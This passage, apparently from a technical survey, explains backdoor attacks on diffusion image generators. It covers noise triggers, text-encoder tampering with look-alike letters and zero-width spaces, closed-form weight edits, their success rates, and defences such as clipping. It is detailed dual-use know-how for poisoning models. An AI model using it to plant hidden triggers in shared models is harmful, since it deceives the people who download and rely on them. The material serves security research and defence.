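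The researchers then fine-tuned a model of 256 × 256 faces from the CelebA-HQ dataset for 100 epochs. Noise containing a pair of eyeglasses was meant to produce a picture of a cat. At a poison rate of 20%, the error fell from 0.385 to 0.003, and the FID improved from 8.43 to 7.43. A second backdoor, with a grey box as the trigger and a hat as the target, was harder to plant. Its error at 20% was 0.066, about a quarter of the clean model's, and fell to 0.001 only at 30%. The researchers ran the face experiments only once, so some of this difference may be due to chance.

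### How often TrojDiff reached its targets

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models of CIFAR-10 images and 64 × 64 CelebA faces for 100,000 steps. One trigger was a Hello Kitty picture blended into all the noise, with γ = 0.6. The other was a white square in the bottom right corner, a tenth of the image's size. The known class was horses on CIFAR-10 and smiling faces with heavy make-up and slightly open mouths on CelebA. The new class was the handwritten digit 8, and the fixed picture was Mickey Mouse.

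They measured the ASR with an image classifier and tested modified versions of two samplers: DDPM, which adds fresh noise at each step, and DDIM, which they ran without fresh noise. Each cell lists the blended trigger's result first, then the white square's.

| | Known class | Handwritten 8 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DDPM | 90.1%, 79.3% | 99.3%, 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10, DDIM | 87.3%, 81.5% | 97.6%, 98.7% |
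| CelebA, DDPM | 96.9%, 92.4% | 99.2%, 99.7% |
| CelebA, DDIM | 95.4%, 91.0% | 98.3%, 99.4% |

The classifier recognised only 90.0% of real horses and 89.6% of real faces in the target class, so a rate of 90.1% for horses is as good as this test can measure. For Mickey Mouse, the mean squared error never exceeded 0.0006.

A high ASR did not always mean that the images closely resembled real targets. Chen and colleagues also measured the share of triggered images that fell within the range of real target images. For the digit 8 on CIFAR-10, 77% of real test images fell within that range, compared with about 75% of triggered images with DDPM and 65% with DDIM, although the classifier still recognised nearly all of the digits.

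The backdoor itself did little to reduce the quality of ordinary pictures. With DDPM on CIFAR-10, the backdoored models had FIDs between 4.59 and 4.81, close to the 4.60 of a model fine-tuned on clean data. The original model had an FID of 3.18, so a user who compared the download with the original would notice a drop in quality, but it would look like the effect of ordinary fine-tuning.

At a γ of 0.9, the triggered noise looked so much like ordinary noise that the network confused the two, and the ASR for horses fell to 83.4% with DDPM. At 0.3, the trigger dominated the noise and left traces in the finished pictures.

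The white square also needed some randomness, so Chen and colleagues kept 10% noise inside it. When they removed that noise, the share of realistic 8s on CIFAR-10 fell from 75.3% to 40.1% with DDPM, and an odd grey patch appeared in the corner. Without noise, the square is the same every time, so the network cannot turn those pixels into many different digits.

### Why BadDiffusion fails with deterministic samplers

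BadDiffusion's backdoor was much less effective with the DDIM sampler than with the standard one. With a poison rate of 10% and the same stop sign as trigger and target, the error was 0.009 with the standard sampler and 0.128 with DDIM, not far below a clean model's 0.148. Chou and colleagues attributed this to the different assumptions behind the newer samplers, and gave a more exact reason in their next paper.

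Many fast samplers are deterministic, which means that they add no fresh noise after the start. In the VillanDiffusion paper, Chou and colleagues write random and deterministic samplers as one equation for the change in x over a small step:

dx = [F · x − ((1 + ζ)/2) · G² · ε_θ] dt + fresh noise proportional to √ζ

F and G depend only on the noise schedule. Setting ζ = 1 gives a fully random sampler, and ζ = 0 gives a deterministic one that adds no fresh noise and gives the predicted noise half the weight. The halving makes sense for clean images, because a sampler that keeps adding noise must also remove more of it.

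The halving is a problem for a backdoor because moving from the trigger to the target takes the same push at every step, whichever sampler the user runs. BadDiffusion delivers that push through the noise prediction, so a deterministic sampler applies only half of it. To compensate, the network would have to add about √(1 − ᾱ_t) · r to its prediction instead of half that amount. For the pixel above, it would have to output 0.57, but BadDiffusion trained it to output 0.78.

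VillanDiffusion's loss makes this adjustment explicit:

L = w_c · ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖² + w_p · ‖ε − [2H/((1 + ζ)G²)] · r − ε_θ(x′_t, t)‖²

The weights w_c and w_p set how much each sample counts towards normal behaviour and towards the backdoor. H is the push that the trigger requires. It is negative in the models discussed so far, so the correction has the same sign as in BadDiffusion. With ζ = 1 the second term is BadDiffusion's loss, and with ζ = 0 the correction doubles.

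The loss is also "unified" across noise schedules. The poisoned noising formula is α̂(t) · y + ρ̂(t) · r + β̂(t) · ε, and the attacker can set the three coefficients to match the schedule of the model under attack. In BadDiffusion, they are √ᾱ_t, 1 − √ᾱ_t and √(1 − ᾱ_t). The formula also covers score-based models, an older family that adds noise without shrinking the image.

The researchers tested the explanation with DDIM, a sampler whose setting η controls the amount of fresh noise, from 0 (deterministic) to 1 (as random as the original sampler). The table gives the error for the stop sign trigger and the hat target at a poison rate of 20%. A clean model's error is about 0.24.

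| η | BadDiffusion | VillanDiffusion, trained with ζ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.00004 |
| 0.2 | 0.236 | 0.000004 |
| 0.4 | 0.237 | 0.003 |
| 0.6 | 0.239 | 0.087 |
| 0.8 | 0.240 | 0.179 |
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.146 |

BadDiffusion works only at η = 1, as expected from the derivation. One passage in the paper has this reversed, with BadDiffusion doing badly at η = 1 and well at η = 0. That appears to be a mistake, since the numbers and discussion in the appendix agree with the derivation.

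The table also shows a weakness in VillanDiffusion. The attacker has to choose ζ before releasing the checkpoint, and the backdoor becomes unreliable if the user then picks a sampler of the other kind.

### VillanDiffusion's results with seven samplers

Chou and colleagues fine-tuned the same CIFAR-10 model for 100 epochs and tested it with seven samplers: DDIM, DEIS, DPM-Solver, DPM-Solver++, Heun, PNDM and UniPC. They left the samplers unmodified, unlike TrojDiff. These are the errors for the stop sign and the hat with three of them:

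| Poison rate | DDIM | PNDM | UniPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.240 | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| 5% | 0.058 | 0.049 | 0.025 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.012 |
| 20% | 0.00003 | 0.00006 | 0.0001 |

As with BadDiffusion, a poisoning rate of 5% was too low to reproduce the target image reliably, and 20% was plenty. At 20%, the error with the UniPC sampler was 0.0001 for VillanDiffusion and 0.235 for BadDiffusion. The backdoored model still produced good ordinary pictures, with an FID of 8.97 compared with 11.15 for the clean model (lower is better).

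The evidence that the attack works across seven samplers is weaker than it appears. For one target, the appendix lists identical FIDs and errors for UniPC, DEIS, DPM-Solver and DPM-Solver++ at every poison rate, and PNDM and Heun share another identical set. Different samplers normally produce slightly different images, so some of these rows may come from the same run. If so, the results amount to about three independent tests, all of them successful.

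On the larger CelebA-HQ faces, the attack took 1,500 epochs and was less reliable. With the eyeglasses trigger at a 20% poison rate, the error was 0.003 for second-order DPM-Solver but 0.335 for third-order, close to a clean model's 0.385. The paper also reports FID increases of about 25% to 85% on this dataset, which a careful user might notice.

### Clipping stopped one attack and not the other

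Chou and colleagues found a defence against BadDiffusion by accident. At each step, the sampler can estimate the finished image from the current noisy one:

x̂_0 = [x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)]/√ᾱ_t

The defence, called inference-time clipping, sets any estimated pixel value outside the range −1 to 1 to the nearest limit before the sampler continues. It needs no knowledge of the trigger and no retraining.

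With the stop sign as the trigger, the hat as the target and a poison rate of 20%, clipping raised the error from 0.0003 to 0.168, close to the 0.176 of a clean model with clipping. The FID hardly changed. Clipping was less effective when the trigger was the grey box. The error for the hat rose only to 0.109, compared with 0.174 for a clean model, so some of the outputs probably still resembled the hat. When the target was a pattern in the corner, much of the backdoor survived clipping at a poison rate of 90%.

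Chou and colleagues suspected that clipping weakens the trigger and sends the sampler back to its ordinary route, but they left the mechanism to future work. The formulas above suggest an explanation. If the network has learned BadDiffusion's loss perfectly, its estimate of the finished image is approximately

y + r · (1 − √ᾱ_t)²/(2√ᾱ_t)

For the example pixel at ᾱ = 0.25, the estimate is 0.875, which clipping does not change. At the first denoising step, where √ᾱ_t is about 0.006, the estimate is roughly −40. BadDiffusion depends on such extreme estimates to keep the trigger present while most of the image is still noise. Clipping changes −40 to −1, which removes nearly all of that effect. The estimate for this pixel stays out of range for about the first third of the 1,000 steps, long enough for much of the trigger to fade.

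VillanDiffusion's correction for deterministic samplers gives a much less extreme estimate, y − (1 − √ᾱ_t) · r. For the same pixel, it never exceeds 1.5, so clipping changes it little.

Clipping also performed poorly in experiments. When Chou and colleagues applied it to VillanDiffusion with UniPC, the hat's error at a poison rate of 20% was 0.006, far below the clean model's 0.233. Clipping weakened the backdoor more in a few other settings, but in most of them the target still appeared. It also made ordinary pictures much worse, raising their FID from 8.97 to 110.76.

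Clipping also raised a clean model's FID from 11.15 to 185.20, so that damage was not specific to backdoored models. It probably happened because the defence had been changed. The VillanDiffusion paper describes clipping "every latent", which seems to mean the noisy image and not the estimate of the finished one. About 32% of ordinary noise values lie outside −1 to 1, and clipping them would harm any model. The test therefore rules out this cruder form of clipping for deterministic samplers, but the original form might do less damage. Two later defences, Elijah and TERD, try to reconstruct the trigger instead.

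### Small models without prompts

Nearly all of these results come from small models that take no text prompt. They generate 32 × 32 pixel images of animals and vehicles, or faces at up to 256 × 256, and most work directly on pixels. Stable Diffusion works on latents and takes a prompt, so the poison rates and training times above may not apply to it.

The test closest to Stable Diffusion used a latent diffusion model of CelebA-HQ faces, again without prompts. Chou and colleagues fine-tuned it for 2,000 epochs, and the backdoor was much harder to plant. With the stop sign as the trigger and UniPC as the sampler, the hat never appeared at poison rates of 30% and 50%, but at 70% the error dropped to 0.001. With the eyeglasses as the trigger and the cat as the target, a 70% rate had almost no effect, and the attack succeeded only at 90%.

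VillanDiffusion assumes that the attacker runs the whole training and can therefore use high poison rates. These did not make ordinary images worse, since the FID with the UniPC sampler was 23.35 for the clean model and 23.01 at a poison rate of 90%. But the 10% to 20% that was enough on CIFAR-10 is a poor guide to the rate needed for latent models.

Score-based models were harder to backdoor. Chou and colleagues had to add many extra training samples that contained only the trigger and noise, and even then about 70% of triggered images came close enough to the target to count as successes.

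The VillanDiffusion paper also derives a loss for noise triggers in text-to-image models, but its experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4 put the trigger in the caption.

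## Backdoors in the text encoder

Noise triggers rarely reach a home user, but every user types a prompt, and the text encoder is the first network to process it. An attacker who tampers with the encoder can change what the rest of the model receives. The first published attack of this kind, RickRolling, dates from November 2022. Struppek and colleagues presented it at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2023.

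### Training a copy of the encoder

RickRolling starts with two copies of the clean text encoder, a teacher E and a student Ẽ. The attacker keeps the teacher fixed, trains the student, and then publishes the student.

Let v be an ordinary prompt, v ⊕ t the same prompt with the trigger in it, and y the attacker's prompt. The student has to turn the triggered prompt into the vectors that the teacher produces for y:

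L_backdoor = average of d(E(y), Ẽ(v ⊕ t))

A second loss keeps the student's output the same as the teacher's for clean prompts w:

L_utility = average of d(E(w), Ẽ(w))

Here d is the negative cosine similarity, which is −1 when two outputs point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The attacker minimises

L = L_utility + β · L_backdoor

where β sets how much the backdoor counts. With the usual setting of β = 0.1, a perfect student would reach −1 − 0.1 = −1.1.

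Struppek and colleagues used captions from the public dataset LAION-Aesthetics as prompts, typically with 128 clean prompts and 32 triggered ones per step. With 64 triggered prompts per step, planting one backdoor in the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 took 100 steps, or about 100 seconds on a V100 graphics card.

### Letters that look the same

RickRolling's usual trigger is the Cyrillic o, which looks like the Latin o but reaches the encoder as a different token. The Greek o (U+03BF) is another look-alike.

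Take the prompt "A boat on a lake, oil painting", which has three o's. RickRolling can either replace the whole prompt or change one attribute of the picture, and the two versions use different training pairs:

| Version | Prompt for the student | Prompt for the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole prompt | All three o's are Cyrillic | "A photo of Rick Astley dancing" |
| Change one attribute | Only the o in "oil" is Cyrillic | "A boat on a lake, black and white photo painting" |

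In the first version, the teacher's prompt is always the same, so the student learns to ignore the boat and the lake. In the second, the attacker's phrase replaces only the word that contains the trigger. The resulting prompt may be clumsy, but it keeps the rest of the user's request, so the result is a black-and-white picture of a boat.

After training, a single Cyrillic o is usually enough to replace the whole prompt. Sometimes traces of the original prompt remain, particularly when the trigger is in an extra keyword such as "oil painting". A likely reason is that CLIP's text encoder processes text from left to right, so a trigger in "oil" cannot affect the vectors for "A boat on a lake", which come before it. The attribute version sometimes failed on celebrities, whose appearance was hard to change.

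Greek, Korean and Armenian look-alikes worked about as well as the Cyrillic letter. Scanning prompts for non-Latin letters could catch these triggers but would miss one made of ordinary words. Later defences such as PEPPER alter the prompt more broadly.

### What the backdoor costs the encoder

The table shows the results when Struppek and colleagues varied β for the whole-prompt version. Each row with a retrained encoder is an average over five encoders, each with a different target prompt. The last column gives the share of photos that CLIP classifies correctly when the tampered text encoder works with CLIP's clean image encoder.

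| Encoder | Similarity to the target, with trigger | Similarity to the clean encoder, without trigger | FID | Photos classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.22 | 1.00 | 17.05 | 69.8% |
| β = 0 (no backdoor) | 0.26 | 0.99 | 17.68 | 69.1% |
| β = 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 17.55 | 69.3% |
| β = 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 17.54 | 69.2% |
| β = 1 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 16.85 | 69.0% |
| β = 10 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 140.91 | 8.8% |
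| Backdoor loss only | 0.99 | 0.27 | 155.49 | 2.2% |

At β = 0.1, the FID rose by about half a point. Retraining without a backdoor raised it slightly more, so the backdoor probably did not cause the increase. Training needs the utility loss, because without it the encoder became useless for ordinary prompts.

The triggered pictures also matched the attacker's prompt well. Their average CLIP similarity score was 30.8, compared with 30.3 for pictures the clean model made when given target prompts directly.

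The researchers planted up to 32 backdoors in one encoder, each with its own trigger character, and the triggers still worked. As the number of whole-prompt backdoors increased, triggered prompts clustered less tightly around their targets and classification accuracy fell slightly, but FID improved. The number of attribute backdoors made little difference.

### Prompts without the trigger can change too

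A backdoored encoder can behave abnormally even without the trigger, although these averages suggest otherwise. Chen and Zhu showed this in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (February 2026). They used RickRolling to link a trigger to black-and-white pictures in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The resulting model sometimes drew a colour picture when given the prompt "a black and white photo of a cat", which contains no trigger. The backdoor had damaged the model's ability to draw black-and-white pictures on request, even though they were the attacker's target.

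They measured the shift in a prompt's meaning as 1 − cos(E(x), Ẽ(x)), which is zero if the clean encoder E and the backdoored encoder Ẽ give prompt x embeddings that point in the same direction. For each style, they compared 120 prompts related to the target, such as "grayscale photo" of various subjects, with 120 neutral prompts.

| Target of the backdoor | Average shift of related prompts, relative to neutral ones |
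|---|---|
| Black-and-white style | 9.43 times |
| Blurry style | 3.17 times |
| Dog | 1.50 times |

The ratios can mislead because the neutral prompts barely moved, so even a small shift in the related prompts can produce a large ratio. The pictures are better evidence of harm. Chen and Zhu generated each picture with both encoders from the same random seed and used a clean CLIP model to score how well it matched its prompt. For the black-and-white backdoor, scores fell significantly more for related prompts than for neutral ones (t = −3.61, p < 0.001). In the worst cases, the score fell by 0.10, about a third of its usual value.

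The dog backdoor showed no significant difference (p = 0.83). The paper still describes severe failures among the worst-affected dog prompts, but there is little support for this in its results. At the 5% point of the distribution, related prompts lost 0.026 and unrelated ones 0.023. At the 1% point, the unrelated prompts did slightly worse.

Chen and Zhu explain the damage with a linear approximation. Let Δ(x) = Ẽ(x) − E(x) be the change in a prompt's vectors, x₀ a prompt for the target, and δ a small change in meaning. Then

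Δ(x₀ + δ) ≈ Δ(x₀) + J · δ

where the matrix J describes how quickly the change grows as the meaning moves away from x₀. The utility loss can keep Δ(x₀) small while J is large, in which case the target prompt stays put but its neighbours move. In the tests, the shift did vary more sharply around black-and-white prompts than around neutral ones, and mostly along a few directions.

Standard tests miss this damage because few of their captions mention the target. If one caption in a hundred lost 0.10 in its CLIP score and the rest lost nothing, the average would fall by only 0.001. The claim that RickRolling preserves clean behaviour therefore holds for average prompts but can fail for prompts close to the target. Some ways of tampering with the text encoder may not cause this damage. When the researchers trained only the vector of one new placeholder word and left the encoder's other weights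 unchanged, they found hardly any.

### Why the rest of the model needs no change

The denoising network receives the prompt only as vectors from the text encoder. If a triggered prompt about a boat produces exactly the vectors for "A photo of Rick Astley dancing", the network generates the same image for both prompts when it starts from the same noise. For clean prompts, the utility loss keeps the vectors close to those the network was trained to use.

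The tampered encoder can therefore replace the original in any system that uses the same type of encoder. Struppek and colleagues put an encoder with 32 backdoors into CLIP Retrieval, an image search engine, without further changes. They searched for "A boat on a lake, oil painting" 32 times, each time with a different look-alike character in place of an "o", and the engine returned images close to the 32 targets.

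A backdoor in the text encoder can produce only images that the denoising network is able to generate, so one aimed at explicit pictures would fail on a model that never learned to make them. The backdoor also cannot force one exact image, because the composition still depends on the starting noise.

An attacker can also edit the encoder without training it. *TWIST* (Li, Liu et al., 2025) adds a matrix uvᵀ to the weights of a single layer, usually the seventh. When that layer receives an internal vector h, its output changes by (v · h)u. The attacker chooses v so that v · h is large for the trigger and close to zero for other words, and chooses u so that the change leads the encoder to produce the target's vectors. The edit took 25 seconds. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the attack succeeded 91% of the time on average, compared with 90% for RickRolling in the same test.

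The edit often survived when users customised the model. The backdoor's average success rate was 88% with five downloaded LoRAs unrelated to the target, and 64% with five LoRAs for dogs, the subject of the backdoor. One of the dog LoRAs disabled the backdoor completely.

### Models with two or three encoders

If an attacker tampers with only the smaller of SDXL's two text encoders, 1,280 of the 2,048 values for each token still encode what the user typed. The denoising network then receives two conflicting descriptions of the image, and it is hard to predict which will dominate.

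*Tuning Just Enough* (2026) tested text-encoder backdoors on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which has three encoders: the two CLIP types used in SDXL and T5-XXL, a much larger language model. The researchers trained a tampered version of each encoder separately, using RickRolling's losses and a Cyrillic o as the trigger, then tried every combination of clean and tampered encoders.

| Target | Smallest set that matched tampering with all three | ASR with that set |
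|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole prompt | All three encoders | 97.8% |
| Replace a dog with another object | The larger CLIP encoder | 100% |
| Change the style | Both CLIP encoders | 99.6% |
| Change "pointing" to another action | Both CLIP encoders | 76% |

Clean encoders thus offer some protection, mainly against attacks that replace the whole prompt, but these attacks still succeeded 70% of the time when the attacker tampered with only the two CLIP encoders. Changing an action was harder whichever encoders the attacker used, perhaps because the denoising network determines much of how people and animals touch or hold each other.

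The encoders' size is not much of an obstacle. The three have a total of about 5.6 billion weights, but the researchers also planted the backdoors by training LoRAs with at most 11.4 million weights, and the success rates hardly changed.

On the SDXL base model, RickRolling reached 90% for whole prompts, 98% for objects and 100% for styles. It trained 818 million weights, the combined size of SDXL's two text encoders, so these results don't show whether tampering with one encoder would be enough.

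Li and colleagues also tested several models, using the ordinary word "dog" as the trigger and a cat as the target:

| Model | RickRolling | TWIST |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 91% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0% | 98% |
| SDXL | 79% | 98% |

TWIST succeeded on version 2.1 by changing the same encoder, so RickRolling's score of zero does not show that this version is safe. RickRolling's settings may have suited the older encoder better. The SDXL figures are also doubtful. The clean model's FID was 83 in this test, compared with about 19 in *Tuning Just Enough*, which suggests that something was wrong with the pictures or with how the researchers compared them.

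In FLUX, a newer model with two encoders, TWIST changed dogs into cats 95% of the time by editing the T5 encoder. None of these experiments included Stable Diffusion 3.5. It uses the same three types of encoder as Stable Diffusion 3, so the attacks would probably work on it too, but the smallest set of encoders that is enough for an attack could be different.

### A backdoor in two halves

People who build custom models often download the text encoder and the denoising network separately. *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models* (Jiang, He and colleagues, November 2024) describes CBACT2I, a backdoor that works only when the victim combines tampered versions of both.

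The backdoor is split between the text encoder and the denoising network, which are linked by a secret signal in the text vectors. For a triggered prompt, the tampered encoder is meant to produce the usual vectors, except that every value in the first one is 2. The attacker separately trains the denoising network to draw the target when it receives this signal and to copy the clean network otherwise. The backdoor needs both tampered parts, because a clean encoder never produces the signal and a clean denoising network has not been trained to respond to it.

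CLIP's encoder reads from left to right, so its first vector should not be able to depend on a trigger later in the prompt. The paper does not explain how this design overcomes that limitation.

Jiang and colleagues tested the attack on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using either a word or the Cyrillic letter "а" as the trigger. When the target was a fixed picture, they measured success with SSIM, a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. When the target was Van Gogh's style, they used an image classifier to count successes.

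| Trigger and target | Both parts tampered | Clean encoder, tampered denoising network |
|---|---|---|
| Word, fixed picture | SSIM 0.95 | SSIM 0.12 |
| Cyrillic a, fixed picture | SSIM 0.94 | SSIM 0.10 |
| Word, Van Gogh style | ASR 93.9% | ASR 8.6% |
| Cyrillic a, Van Gogh style | ASR 94.2% | ASR 4.9% |

The FID rose from 17.12 to between 17.69 and 18.24. The paper reports the same conclusion for the opposite combination, a tampered encoder with a clean denoising network, but gives no figures. It also doesn't report how often the classifier detected Van Gogh's style in the clean model's pictures, so the 4.9% and 8.6% may include false positives.

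The second half lets the attacker produce a fixed picture, which RickRolling cannot do. It also makes the backdoor harder to find, because someone who tests either file with otherwise clean components will see nothing unusual, even if they enter the trigger. However, the attack reaches far fewer victims, since each one has to choose both of the attacker's files. Someone who downloads a complete model gets both halves at once, but an attacker who distributes a complete model could also use a simpler backdoor.

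Jiang and colleagues also compared the vectors of prompts with and without the trigger. Their similarity was 0.93 for CBACT2I and 0.26 for RickRolling, which replaces the whole meaning of the prompt. This makes CBACT2I harder to detect by comparing vectors, though a defender would need to know or guess the trigger to make that comparison.

### Making an encoder forget

The same training can remove unwanted concepts. Struppek and colleagues used words associated with nudity as triggers and an empty text as the target attribute, so that the encoder would ignore those words. In their examples, prompts containing the words no longer produced nudity, but the researchers did not measure how often this worked. Prompts that only implied nudity, such as one about taking a shower, could still produce it.

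*Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors* (2023) extended the idea to personal data. The method maps people's names to neutral phrases in the text encoder and their faces to anonymous vectors in CLIP's image encoder. In the paper's tests, this prevented the privacy attacks with little loss of performance. With an open model, anyone can undo the protection by downloading the original encoder and putting it back.

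## Backdoors in the denoising network that respond to words

Most of the attacks in this section change how the denoising network responds to the vectors of a triggered prompt, and leave the text encoder unchanged. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the denoising network has about seven times as many weights as the text encoder, so training it takes more compute. But the attacker can then choose targets that no prompt could describe, such as an exact patch of pixels in one corner of every picture.

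### BadT2I learns from a frozen clean model

Zhai and colleagues published BadT2I in May 2023. Its usual trigger is a zero-width space, which is invisible on screen but which the text encoder still processes as a token. The attacker freezes a clean copy of the denoising network, ε̂, as the teacher and trains a second copy, ε_θ, as the student.

If the target is a patch, the attacker pastes a 128 × 128-pixel picture into the upper left corner of the training images and adds the trigger to their captions. The student then trains with the ordinary loss:

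L_patch = E ‖ε_θ(z_patch, t, c_tr) − ε‖²

Here z_patch is the noisy latent of an altered image, and c_tr stands for the vectors of its triggered caption.

A style target needs no altered images. The student might receive the trigger followed by "a dog on a beach", while the teacher receives "a dog on a beach, black and white photo". Both get the same noisy latent, and the student learns to make the teacher's prediction:

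L_style = E ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c_tr) − ε̂(z_t, t, c_style)‖²

To turn dogs into cats, the attacker uses pictures of cats. The teacher sees the true caption, such as "a cat sits in an umbrella". The student sees the trigger and the same caption with "dog" in place of "cat":

L_object = E ‖ε_θ(z_cat, t, c_dog,tr) − ε̂(z_cat, t, c_cat)‖²

The attacker had only 250 cat pictures, and a network trained on them directly might have memorised them. The teacher can already generate cats in general, so training the network to match the teacher's predictions reduces that risk.

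All three versions add a loss that keeps the student close to the teacher on clean captions:

L_clean = E ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε̂(z_t, t, c)‖²

The total loss is λ · L_target + (1 − λ) · L_clean, where L_target is one of the three losses above and λ = 0.5. RickRolling uses the same teacher-and-student design as BadT2I, but compares text vectors instead of noise predictions.

### What BadT2I achieved on Stable Diffusion 1.4

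Zhai and colleagues trained with 16 samples per step. The backdoor stopped improving after about 2,000 steps for patches and 8,000 for objects and styles. The 2,000 steps took less than two hours on four A100 graphics cards. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each type of backdoor to count successes.

| Target | ASR | FID (clean model: 12.97) |
|---|---|---|
| Patch (three pictures) | 88.5–98.8% | 13.00–13.44 |
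| Dog becomes cat | 65.8% | 12.75 |
| Motorbike becomes bicycle | 73.0% | 12.95 |
| Style (three styles) | 60.1–75.7% | 13.16–13.25 |

The backdoors hardly affected images generated without the trigger, but they changed an object or a style much less reliably than they added a patch. Zhai and colleagues conclude that diffusion models learn pixel patterns faster than meanings.

The object backdoor responded to some extent to the meaning of words. A triggered prompt about a "puppy" produced a kitten, although the training captions never contained that word. Cross-attention maps showed the trigger acting on the parts of the picture that distinguish a cat from a dog, such as the nose, whiskers and ears.

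Ordinary words were worse triggers at first. When Zhai and colleagues used the phrase "I love diffusion" with plain data poisoning, prompts containing only some of those words also produced the patch. They fixed this by changing the captions in L_clean, half the time adding fragments of the phrase and half the time putting the whole phrase somewhere other than the beginning. The student was trained to behave normally in both cases, so only the complete phrase at the start of a prompt triggered the backdoor.

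The patch backdoor also survived 10,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, after which the mean squared error between the patch and the output was still only 0.068. Fine-tuning removed the backdoor quickly when the researchers put the trigger at the start of clean captions, but a defender would have to find the trigger first.

### Why some words fail as triggers

VillanDiffusion, from June 2023, can also put its trigger in the caption. Chou and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using a fixed picture as the target. They trained a LoRA of rank 4, in which each change to a weight matrix is the product of two matrices, one with four columns and the other with four rows. They trained for 50,000 steps and tried ten triggers, including the ordinary word "kitty" and the invented word "mignneko".

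Some triggers failed because they barely changed the caption's vectors. Suppose a clean caption is encoded as the vectors c, and the same caption with the trigger as c′. The denoising network can respond differently to the two captions only because of the difference c′ − c. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W turns that difference into W(c′ − c). The smaller the difference, the larger the weights must be to produce two clearly different pictures.

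If the two captions had identical vectors, the network would have to make the same prediction for both, and a compromise would minimize the squared error. For example, if the correct noise value is 0 for clean samples and 1 for poisoned ones, and each make up half the data, the best single prediction is 0.5. The experiment showed a milder form of this problem. When the clean and triggered captions had similar vectors, the target appeared about equally often with and without the trigger.

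A trigger's visibility to people therefore has little effect on how well it works. A zero-width space can work well because it adds a token, and a visible word can fail if it hardly changes the encoder's output.

### EvilEdit calculates the weights

*EvilEdit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can plant a word-triggered backdoor without any training or data. This works because the prompt influences the denoising network only through the cross-attention matrices W_K and W_V. If those matrices map the trigger's vector to an output similar to the target's, the network draws the target.

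Let c_tr be the trigger's vector, c_ta the target's, W one of the original matrices and W* its replacement. The attacker chooses W* to minimise

‖W*c_tr − Wc_ta‖² + λ‖W* − W‖²

The first term moves the trigger's output to the target's. The second, which adds up the squared changes to all the weights, keeps the new matrix close to the old one. This is a least-squares problem, so setting its derivative to zero gives the exact answer:

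W* = (W c_ta c_trᵀ + λW)(c_tr c_trᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The attacker applies the formula once to each key and value matrix. For a single trigger vector, it simplifies to

W* = W + W(c_ta − c_tr) · c_trᵀ/(λ + ‖c_tr‖²)

In this version, a word with vector x shifts in the direction of the attack by an amount proportional to c_tr · x. The attack therefore also shifts words whose vectors are similar to the trigger's vector, c_tr, but leaves words with orthogonal vectors unchanged.

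Take a two-dimensional example in which W is the identity matrix, the trigger is (3, 0), the target is (0, 3) and λ = 1. The formula gives

W* = [0.1, 0; 0.9, 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The trigger's output moves from (3, 0) to (0.3, 2.7), which is 90% of the way to the target. But a related word at (2, 2) moves to (0.2, 3.8).

That side effect is a problem when the trigger is a phrase such as "beautiful cat", because "beautiful" and "cat" should keep their meanings when used separately. Wang, Guo and colleagues therefore add a term ‖W*c_p − Wc_p‖² for each word p in the phrase, and the new problem also has an exact solution. The table shows the result in the example when the attacker protects the word at (2, 2).

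| Vector | Original output | Plain edit | Edit with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (0.3, 2.7) | (0.5, 2.5) |
| Word in the phrase (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (0.2, 3.8) | (1.67, 2.33) |
| Unrelated word (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (1.33, 0.67) |

Protecting one word weakens the backdoor slightly and, in this example, disturbs a word that the plain edit had not affected. This interference occurs because the example has only two dimensions for three words. The text vectors of Stable Diffusion 1.5 have 768 dimensions, so a single edit can avoid most of it.

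### One second, and a success rate of 100%

EvilEdit took one second to edit Stable Diffusion 1.5 and changed 19.2 million weights, or 2.2% of the denoising network. With "beautiful cat" as the trigger and a zebra as the target, an image classifier labeled all 1,000 test images as zebras. In the same comparison, RickRolling succeeded 98.4% of the time and BadT2I 47.5%. BadT2I's training took 43,962 seconds, about 12 hours. EvilEdit raised the FID only from 16.16 to 16.29.

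The perfect score comes from an easy test. Every image used the prompt "a photo of a beautiful cat", and a classifier is unlikely to miss a zebra. EvilEdit did much worse in Lin and colleagues' dog-to-cat test. The speed is more certain than the success rate because it follows from the formula.

EvilEdit can also use a picture as its target. The attacker first searches for a text vector that makes the model reproduce the picture, then makes the same edit. The search took another 301 seconds. This version also reached a 100% success rate, but the test counted any zebra as a success, so the result doesn't show that the model copied the picture closely.

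Wang, Guo and colleagues planted five backdoors at once and reached an ASR of 99.5%, though ordinary pictures changed more with each backdoor they added. After they fine-tuned a backdoored model for 1,500 steps, the backdoor still worked, with an ASR that the paper gives as 90% in one place and 80% in another.

### Fewer blocks, fewer timesteps and fewer samples

Editing suits targets that the model can already generate. An attacker who wants an exact picture or patch still has to train the model, though work from 2025 and 2026 has reduced the resources this takes.

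Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *BadBlocks*, trained only a few layers in the upsampling part of the U-Net, the half that builds the output back up to full size. They froze everything else and used the ordinary diffusion loss on poisoned data. The table gives their measurements on an A40 graphics card; times are for one pass through 20,000 samples.

| Attack | Weights trained | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
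| VillanDiffusion | 1,066 million | 21.4 GB | 9.5 hours |
| BadT2I | 859 million | 18.5 GB | 7.5 hours |
| RickRolling | 123 million | 7.0 GB | 3.2 hours |
| BadBlocks | 18 million | 5.6 GB | 1.4 hours |

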